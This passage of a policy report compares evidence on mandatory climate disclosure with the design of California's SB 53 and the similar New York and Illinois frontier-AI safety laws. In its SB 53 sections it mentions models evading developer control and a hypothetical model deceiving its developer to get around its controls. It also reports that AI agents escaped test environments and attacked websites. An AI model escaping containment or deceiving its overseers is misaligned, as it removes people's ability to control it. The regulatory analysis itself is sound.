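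Witney concludes that the UK studies suggest, but do not prove, that the rule caused the cuts. In one of them, Tang and Demeritt examined 139 companies and found only limited evidence of substantial reductions. Between 2014 and 2015, emissions at 72 per cent of these companies rose or fell by less than 10 per cent.

### Factories and power stations in the United States

Most US industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year must report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures for each site. The sites began measuring in 2010, and the EPA published the first data in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared them with Canadian sites because many of those had been reporting publicly since 2004. Between 2010 and 2013, emissions at the US sites fell by 7.9 per cent relative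 to the Canadian ones, and the fall began only after the EPA published the data.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the two countries' economies may have diverged for other reasons. Fracking, for example, was making natural gas more plentiful in the United States, and gas emits less carbon dioxide than oil or coal. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices and for trends in each industry, and the gap between the two countries had been stable before publication. But four years is a short period for studying equipment that lasts decades.

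Tomar excluded power stations, which had already been reporting their emissions for years. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied them in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*. They compared carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour at power stations in the EPA programme and at smaller, exempt ones between 2004 and 2018. This rate fell by 7 per cent at the reporting plants relative to the exempt ones. When they calculated emissions from the fuel each plant burned, the fall was only about 4 per cent.

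Cheap gas is a bigger problem for this study. Coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely to switch fuel than exempt ones, but many would have had a reason to switch anyway. Yang and colleagues reply that the 25,000-tonne threshold is arbitrary, so cheap gas should have had the same effect on plants just above and just below it. That is a good argument for plants close to the threshold, but their main estimate compares all reporting plants with all exempt ones, and a large coal plant may gain far more from switching than a small oil-fired generator that runs a few days a year.

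A lower emission rate also doesn't guarantee lower emissions. If a plant cuts its rate by 7 per cent but generates 10 per cent more electricity, it emits slightly more. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same programme at the company level and found that participating companies had reduced their emissions per unit of activity more than others had, but not their total emissions. This conflicts with Tomar's result for individual sites, so the evidence that the programme reduced total emissions rests mainly on Tomar's study.

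### Emissions that moved

In the power station study, companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants lowered the emission rate at their reporting plants but raised it by 25 to 56 per cent at their exempt ones. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that companies found disclosure burdensome and shifted their dirtier generation to plants that did not have to report it.

The shift also makes the 7 per cent estimate harder to interpret, because the exempt plants are the comparison group. If the rate falls by 4 per cent at reporting plants and rises by 3 per cent at exempt ones, the method overstates the cut at reporting plants as about 7 per cent. The shift probably did not cancel the whole benefit, since the exempt plants were small. A 25 per cent rise at a plant emitting 20,000 tonnes adds 5,000 tonnes, while a 7 per cent cut at a plant emitting a million tonnes avoids 70,000.

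The UK study cannot rule out a similar shift, because the EU register doesn't cover factories outside Europe. The register also counts only direct emissions, so a steelmaker that closed its coal-fired generator and bought electricity from the grid would show a large cut, even if the grid burned just as much coal to supply it.

Tomar's evidence suggests that companies were not moving production abroad. Emissions fell most in industries such as cement and concrete, whose products are too heavy to ship far, rather than in industries that can move easily. Tan, Luo and Su, in *Mandatory GHG disclosure and corporate emissions*, compared reporting rules across countries and found that Scope 3 emissions also fell, which they interpret as real improvement rather than a shift to suppliers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because companies often estimate Scope 3 emissions from industry averages,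 which might not reflect a shift of polluting work to a particular supplier.

### Investors who reported their climate policies

A French law that took effect in January 2016 required insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report each year on their exposure to climate risk and their policies for limiting climate change. In *Showing off cleaner hands*, Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021) compared these investors' holdings of fossil fuel company shares and bonds with those of financial institutions not covered by the law, including some in other euro area countries. According to Nguyen, the investors covered by the law cut their holdings by "some 40%" relative to the comparison group.

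This is much larger than any of the effects on emissions, but shareholdings are easier to change than emissions. When an insurer sells its oil shares, somebody else buys them, and the oil company pumps as much as before unless the sales make it more expensive to raise money. The law's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Paris climate conference, which France hosted just before the law took effect and which may have put more public pressure on French investors than on investors elsewhere.

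*Taking climate-related disclosure to the next level* (Hilke, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the law's first three years had "yielded mixed results". The two findings are compatible, since investors can sell fossil fuel shares and still publish poor reports about their strategy.

### Plans rather than emissions

The French investor study comes closest to testing the disclosure of plans, because the investors had to describe their policies. But they also reported their exposure at the same time, so the study cannot show which of the two mattered. The other studies concern emissions figures. Witney notes that the UK's 2013 rule did not require companies to describe how they were dealing with climate change's effects on their business, or any plans to adapt.

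Evidence that emissions reporting works is only weak evidence that plan disclosure works. A company has to change its operations to lower an accurate emissions figure, even if it only starts buying electricity that it used to generate, but it can improve a plan just by rewriting it. The same caution applies to safety frameworks, since the risks they cover have no agreed unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide.

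Another French law might allow a more direct test. Since 2012, organisations with more than 500 employees have had to produce an emissions report and update it every three or four years. The report should include reduction targets and a transition plan. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (2024) evaluates the law's impact on private companies. But the emissions figures, targets and plan are all in the same report, so comparing companies above and below 500 employees would measure the combined effect of all three.

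The best recent evidence on companies' own promises concerns voluntary ones. In *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) used the fact that companies adopted net-zero targets in different years. They matched companies that had set a target with similar ones and compared changes in their emissions and climate governance. They found little evidence of large or immediate emission cuts, or of broad changes in governance, after companies adopted a target.

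Companies choose whether to set a target, and those that already expect to cut their emissions are probably more likely to set one, which would make targets look more effective than they are. The study found little effect despite this likely bias, so its result is fairly persuasive evidence about the short term. It is weaker evidence about the long term. If the steelmaker in the earlier examples sets a target in 2027 and replaces its blast furnace in 2031, its emissions will barely change for four years even if it does everything it promised.

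The study also does not show what happens when a law prescribes a plan's contents and makes the company report its progress every year. Some UK evidence is discouraging. Witney cites research showing that UK rules based on the TCFD recommendations, which cover strategy and targets as well as emissions, led companies to make more environmental claims in their annual reports, but it is not clear that the companies also changed what they did. Witney and colleagues are now interviewing decision-makers at these companies to find out.

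### Measuring vague commitments

Bingler, Kraus and Leippold (2021) trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on thousands of sentences about climate risk. They used it to read the annual reports of companies that had declared support for the TCFD recommendations, which were voluntary in most countries. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, they concluded that this support was "mostly cheap talk" and that companies had been selective about which topics they covered.

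*How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of how vague companies' climate commitments are. People label sample paragraphs by hand, and a model is trained on these until it can label new text the same way. The model then picks out the paragraphs in a report that deal with climate, finds those that contain a commitment or an action, and sorts these into specific and vague. It would count "we are committed to cleaner steel" as vague and "we will close one blast furnace by December 2031" as specific. The cheap talk index is the share of commitments that are vague, so a report with ten commitments, seven of them vague, scores 0.7.

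Bingler and colleagues applied the measure to 14,584 annual reports that large listed companies published between 2010 and 2020. Companies with more cheap talk tended to have higher emissions and greater reputation risk, according to a summary of *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*. Bingler and colleagues also found less cheap talk at companies where climate initiatives had engaged directly with management, but voluntary disclosure frameworks did little to prevent it.

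The link between wording and emissions is a correlation, and a company's conduct may shape its wording rather than the reverse. A steelmaker that has ordered a new furnace can write about its cost and opening date, while one that has ordered nothing can only write about ambitions. A law that forced the second company to be more specific would not necessarily lead it to buy a furnace. Vague wording may still be a warning sign that helps a regulator decide which plans to read first.

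The classifier also measures only how a commitment is worded, not whether it is true. "We will close one blast furnace by December 2031" counts as specific even if the board has no intention of closing it. Companies that know how readers score their reports can add dates and numbers to score better. Newer models can also measure tone and the ambition of targets, as *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) explains, but they too rely on the company's own text.

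The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Don't just take their word for it* points out that almost every method of checking transition plans relies on the company's own plans and emissions figures. The group proposes starting with the company's physical assets instead. For a steelmaker, that would mean checking which furnaces it operates, how old they are, and whether its plan is possible with them.

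Reporting emissions figures may give companies less opportunity to use boilerplate. A study by Grewal and colleagues, included in Witney's review, found that the UK's emissions rule reduced misleading claims about carbon, and also about pollution, water and waste. A company that publishes its emissions probably finds it harder to exaggerate its progress, because readers can check its claims against the figures.

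### How reporting might lead to cuts

In Fung and colleagues' account, the effect of disclosure depends on readers reacting to it and companies responding to those readers. For climate reporting, the obvious readers are investors. In the US study, power stations with listed owners cut their emission rate by 10 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for all reporting plants. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to shareholder pressure. Witney also cites evidence that large investors reduced their holdings in high-emitting UK companies after 2013.

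Other results make investors a less convincing explanation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. Share prices of companies with high emissions did not react differently when the EPA published the data, and the cuts were, if anything, larger at sites whose owners were not publicly listed. *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2025) studied Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate change, and found no evidence that it had improved companies' disclosure or reduced their emissions. This seems to conflict with the finding that direct engagement reduces cheap talk, although companies can write more precisely without disclosing more or emitting less.

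The studies may differ because the figures appeared in different places. UK companies had to put a total in their annual report, which investors read. The EPA put figures for individual sites on a government website, and Tomar needed between 50 and 100 hours to identify and classify the sites' parent companies. Tomar accepts that a rule aimed at investors could reduce emissions through their scrutiny instead.

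Tomar's explanation is that site managers compared themselves with their competitors. The test uses the delay in publication, since in 2012 managers could see their competitors' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Sites that looked carbon-intensive next to local competitors in the 2010 data made larger cuts in 2012, whereas the unpublished 2011 data did not predict which sites would cut. If these sites had been improving anyway, the 2011 data should have predicted the cuts better. The gap between high and low emitters in the same industry also narrowed after publication.

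Tomar had no direct figures for how much each site produced and had to estimate output from the site's other pollutants. This is still the most detailed evidence for any of the routes. It also suggests that the level of detail in a disclosure matters. An engineer could learn something from the US data, which often covered individual boilers and furnaces, but a manager would learn much less from a competitor's statement that it intends to improve efficiency.

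Reporting might also cut emissions even if nobody outside the company reads the reports, if measuring emissions makes managers notice waste. Tang and Demeritt's interviews provide some support for this. Senior managers paid more attention to climate change after the 2013 rule, and many companies in energy-intensive industries apparently cut emissions because they saw a chance to save money. In the United States, however, Tomar found no significant change in 2010 and 2011, when sites were measuring their emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA. That result is imprecise, partly because Tomar had to estimate emissions before 2010 from carbon monoxide data. The margin of error runs from a 3 per cent cut to an 11 per cent rise, which rules out a large effect from measurement alone but not a small one.

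Finally, companies may cut emissions because they expect stricter laws. The EPA programme existed partly to prepare for such laws, and Tomar found that sites in states whose senators supported climate legislation cut their emissions by about 5 per cent more than other US sites. Companies were not assigned to those states at random, but the pattern also appeared within states over time. When a state's senators became more supportive of climate laws, emissions at its sites fell further, and this link was clear only in the period after the data became public. In the UK, Tang and Demeritt found that regulatory pressure drove the cuts at companies in regulated industries such as utilities.

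If fear of regulation explains much of the effect, companies respond to a reporting duty partly because a stricter law might follow. They would then have less reason to respond once legislators had shown that they were unlikely to go further. The EU may have signalled this by repealing Article 22, and companies' reports over the next few years could show whether the repeal weakened their response.

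## California's SB 53: publishing a safety framework and having to follow it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The Act requires the largest developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how strict it is. This duty is much like the one the EU repealed for climate plans.

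### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

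Only large frontier developers need a safety framework. A start-up with $300 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, report serious incidents, and not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine for a start-up that ignores these duties.

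The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 60 deaths in separate incidents would fall outside the definition. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

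### A duty to comply, with no "best efforts"

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Implementing presumably means setting up the procedures, and complying means following them each time, though the Act defines neither word.

Suppose a developer's framework says, "Before we release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, outside testers will spend four weeks trying to get past its safeguards." If the developer releases such a model after only three weeks of testing, it has broken the law, even if the safeguards work perfectly and the testers lost the fourth week to a computer failure. Under Article 22 of the EU directive, the test would have been whether a company had made its best efforts. SB 53 has no best-efforts wording, so the strength of the duty depends on how the developer words its framework.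 If the developer had written "we will try to arrange four weeks of outside testing," it would have committed to an effort rather than a result.

### Ten matters and no minimum

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. The table summarizes them and lists the main decisions left to the developer. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

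| Matter | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating national, international and industry standards | Which standards to adopt, if any |
| 2. Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where the thresholds lie and which tests to use |
| 3. Applying safeguards based on those assessments | Which safeguards, and how strong |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Which results would stop a release |
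| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whether outsiders test anything, and how much they see |
| 6. Updating the framework | What triggers an update |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | How capable a thief the security should withstand |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Who watches for them and what happens next |
| 9. Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the framework |
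| 10. Managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | How closely to monitor the company's own use |

The word "approaches" makes the list easy to satisfy. For example, the framework has to cover outside testing, but the Act does not require the developer to arrange any. A developer could arguably satisfy this requirement by writing, "We do not use outside testers because our own staff know our models best." If the framework never mentioned outside testing, the Attorney General could seek a penalty against the developer for failing to publish a compliant document.

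Vague entries are harder to judge. If a developer writes only "we assess our models for serious risks and apply appropriate safeguards", the Attorney General could argue that the framework doesn't describe how the developer defines its thresholds. The developer could fix this by adding a threshold, even one that biologists think is far too high, such as "We consider a model dangerous if it could design and release a new pathogen without human help."

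The Act arguably contains a minimum. It defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document that provided for no mitigation might not qualify. A weak framework still would. According to a July 2025 analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the final Act does not either. SB 53 therefore requires developers to follow their plans but sets no benchmark for whether those plans are adequate.

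*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California makes in implementing the Act. The Act gives no agency a general power to write rules on this, so a court case or an amendment may be needed to settle it.

### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not set a standard for the justification, so a developer could say that its competitors have weaker rules, though publishing that would be embarrassing.

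The 30 days start when the developer makes the change. A developer could cut its outside testing from four weeks to one on 1 March, release a model on 8 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. The Act does not specify whether the old framework still binds the developer until 30 March. The Attorney General would have a good argument that it does, because otherwise a developer could excuse almost any recent breach by claiming that it had already changed its policy.

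### Reports to the public and to the state

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model. The developer writes the summary, and the Act does not require it to say how long the tests lasted, so in the example a reader on 8 March might not learn that the testers had only a week.

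Some risks arise before release, while the developer's own staff are using a model. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises the concern that developers will file them even when nothing has changed, and that the summaries will become a formality unless the office analyses them properly.

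Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's website without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it. The developer would have to report it if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

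Developers can redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer might redact the test score that triggers a safeguard, arguing that attackers could use it. Readers could not then check whether the developer had followed its rule. The Act does not require the developer to show the state the unredacted version, although the Attorney General could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit.

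### False statements and the good-faith exception

The Act bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption is narrower than the protection section 463 gives UK directors for climate statements in a strategic report, which covers an honest mistake even if it was careless.

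The exception applies only to statements. Suppose the developer's framework requires four weeks of outside testing, and the testing company stops after three but tells the developer it completed all four. If the developer reasonably believed this, the Act would excuse its public statement that it had followed its framework, but releasing the model would still breach the duty to comply.

### Small penalties and few ways to find a breach

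Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue. Under the EU directive, the maximum fine for a company of that size would have been at least $2.5 billion.

It is unclear how a court would count violations. If each day that the model stayed on the market were a separate violation, a year-long breach could cost $365 million, but a court could also count the release as a single violation. In that case the fine alone would be a poor deterrent. A developer that sees a one-in-ten chance that the state will discover the breach and win the full $1 million has an expected penalty of $100,000, far less than the $100 million in sales it might lose by waiting another week. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise might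 worry the developer more, because customers, staff and legislators would hear about it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, criticises the Act in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) for providing "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

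The Act protects some whistleblowers. If staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents have reasonable cause to report a breach of the Act to the Attorney General, the developer may not retaliate against them for doing so. If one of them sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about each report. These protections don't cover an engineer who works on something else and notices a breach, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

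### The incentive to promise little

A competitor with the phrase "considers outside testing where appropriate" in its framework could release a similar model with no outside testing and still comply with SB 53, whereas the developer that promised four weeks and allowed three has not complied. That developer's lawyers will probably advise it to replace "four weeks" with "a reasonable period". In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, an agency could reject that wording, but in California nobody has to approve a framework before it takes effect.

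Other pressures favor stricter frameworks. Journalists and researchers can compare the frameworks written under the Act with the developers' earlier voluntary ones. A developer that later weakens its framework must publicly justify the change. If industry standards become more demanding, a developer that does not adopt them will still have to describe its approach to them. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place, so the victims of an accident could still sue for negligence and point out that competitors had promised more. But the risk of lawsuits could also discourage strict frameworks, since victims could use one against a developer that had ignored it.

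Most of these pressures depend on somebody reading the frameworks closely. The threat of a stricter law is an exception, because a developer whose framework has become obviously evasive gives legislators a reason to pass one. California has already rejected one stricter law and is now considering another.

### From SB 1047 to the final text

In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is an adequacy benchmark, though a vague one. It would also have required developers to have a way to shut their models down. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026 and give the Attorney General the unredacted audit report on request. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group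 of experts for advice.

Bommasani and colleagues published their final report in June 2025, outlining an approach that became known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* explains that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because developers have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify their claims. The approach is also meant to give legislators evidence for later laws, since acting early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave the public exposed.

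The experts' historical cases mainly support verifying what companies report. *California Reframes AI Regulations*, a summary of their report, mentions that oil and tobacco interests misrepresented data and that legislators can guard against this by using a variety of sources. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and cancer long after their own researchers had found evidence of it. Oil companies cast doubt on global warming even though their own scientists had predicted it fairly well. These firms knew more than almost anyone about the harm they were causing, as AI developers may today, so a law that relied only on their own accounts would have failed. The experts also recommended mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and SB 53 contains both.

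Wiener cited the experts' report when he added the framework requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. One draft of the bill, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required developers to describe their testing procedures and other matters "in specific detail". It would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, then sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing the audit.

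Legislators deleted the audit and, in a later version, replaced "describes in specific detail" with the present wording about how the developer "approaches" each matter. An analysis for the California Assembly attributes changes in the bill to opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. They also strengthened parts of it. The version that dropped "specific detail" added the confidential summaries on internal use and opened the anonymous internal channel to reports of any breach of the Act, where the previous draft had covered only serious dangers and misleading statements.

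Without the audit, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. An auditor could have filled part of the gap by checking how long the outside testers had really worked. Developers could still have promised little, because the auditor would have compared each developer only with its own protocol. The competitor that merely "considers" outside testing would have passed. An audit might even have made precise promises less attractive, since auditors would have found more of the breaches.

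Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the final Act with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Plans for mandatory standards

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A developer that already takes costly precautions can gain from a stricter law that makes its competitors take them too.

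On 18 September, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' websites, Newsom issued an executive order giving two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. According to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, the agencies were to consider requiring outside safety evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires. They were also to work out how to require a "kill switch", an idea from the bill that Newsom had vetoed, and how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". That extension would cover a model that breaks into a website without injuring anyone, a case SB 53 leaves out.

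The state published the recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes them as follows:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- They would report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
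- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Governor Newsom had recently signed two laws that could provide third parties to check compliance: SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors.

SB 53 has no benchmark for whether a framework is adequate, and baseline standards would add one. If the state required at least three weeks of outside testing for a dangerous model, the competitor that only "considers" testing would be in breach. The developer that promised four weeks could still reduce its promise to three. A minimum standard therefore stops developers from promising less than the minimum but gives them no reason to promise more. The governor's announcement does not set the level of any standard.

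None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Legislators will also start to receive evidence from SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers.

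### The threat from federal law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2025 Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI rules as part of President Trump's spending package, according to Government Technology, but the Senate removed it before the package became law. CSIS lists two later White House actions, an executive order on a national AI policy framework in December 2025 and recommendations for legislation in March 2026. An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself, because preemption requires a federal statute or a regulation made under one.

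Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. The law has no equivalent provision for safety frameworks.

Congress could also adopt SB 53's approach nationally. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the Act a blueprint for other states while there is no comprehensive federal framework. In November 2026 Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress instead copied the Act as it stands and barred states from going further, California could not add its baseline standards.

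### Compelled speech and the climate disclosure cases

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Business groups have used it to challenge two California climate laws that Newsom signed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

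On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on whether the state could enforce the laws while the lawsuit continues. The divided panel ruled differently on different kinds of disclosure, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

The court allowed California to require companies to report their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. The majority considered this commercial speech, which a state can compel if doing so directly advances a substantial interest. It accepted informing investors and reducing emissions as substantial interests, and credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7 to 8 per cent under mandatory reporting. Research on disclosure has therefore begun to influence what the law permits.

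The majority did not treat Scope 3 reporting as commercial speech, because it concerns third parties' conduct. The majority applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to that interest. California had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

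All of SB 261 failed the same test. The majority held that it forced companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should influence their business strategy. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments". It also thought the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

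The ruling is preliminary, and the court could still reach a different conclusion after a full hearing of the evidence. WilmerHale thought one side would likely ask for a rehearing by a larger panel. Meanwhile, the lower court must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can survive without the Scope 3 requirement.

None of this concerned AI, but a challenge to SB 53 could use the same distinctions. Test results and whether outside evaluators were involved are facts about the developer's own product, much like a factory's emissions. A safety framework is closer to an SB 261 report, because it contains predictions about which capabilities could lead to a catastrophe and opinions about which safeguards are good enough. The state could answer that a framework mostly describes procedures the developer has actually adopted, and that a developer can write that it considers a catastrophe very unlikely.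 The state would find it harder to produce evidence that publication makes AI safer, because the Act has applied for less than a year and nobody has had time to do studies like those on emissions.

The ruling might also favour stricter regulation. The court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies discuss climate risk. By the same reasoning, requiring a developer to arrange three weeks of outside testing regulates conduct, so it should be easier to defend under the First Amendment than requiring the developer to publish its approach to testing. SB 53's duty to comply also regulates conduct, but it needs a framework for developers to comply with. The Act makes its provisions severable, so a court could strike down the duty to publish and leave the duties to write, implement and comply. Developers would then have to follow documents that the public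 could not read, and the Attorney General would be even less likely to learn of a breach.

Elon Musk's company xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a case about another Californian law, AB 2013, which makes AI developers publish documentation about their training data. xAI argued, among other things, that the state was indirectly trying to influence the views xAI's models express. The judge found nothing in the wording of the law to support this, according to passages from the ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. On 4 March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law, but warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and law. AB 2013 asks mainly for facts, so if the courts strike it down, SB 53's frameworks will look vulnerable. Even if they uphold it, a court could still decide that a framework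 contains too much opinion for the state to compel.

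## New York and Illinois: similar duties, with outside audits in Illinois

California's legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's legislators removed one from a very similar bill. Illinois enacted the requirement in July 2026. The three laws are otherwise so alike that Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, thinks they look intentionally coordinated.

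### How New York's law differs from California's

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it. The final version followed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite adopted California's definitions, its ten matters and its duty to follow the framework. It also dropped a ban on releasing any model that its developer had determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines by 90%. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) mentions reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's text.

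The table shows the main differences that remain, with Illinois included for comparison.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
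| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

The words "in detail" come from the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). California removed similar words from a draft. A developer that writes only that it "considers outside testing where appropriate" has probably described its approach well enough for California, but New York's Attorney General could argue that it has given no detail.

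The new office could also settle the question itself through its general power to write regulations under the Act. The office, which large developers fund, may require developers to send it their frameworks or publish more information. If developers publish a single framework for all three states, as seems likely, New York's office could end up deciding how detailed it has to be.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

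According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act requires large frontier developers to register with the state from January 2027. A year later, they must also have a framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

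The audit covers one section of the Act, which contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, the rules on transparency reports and redactions, and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported an incident within 72 hours.

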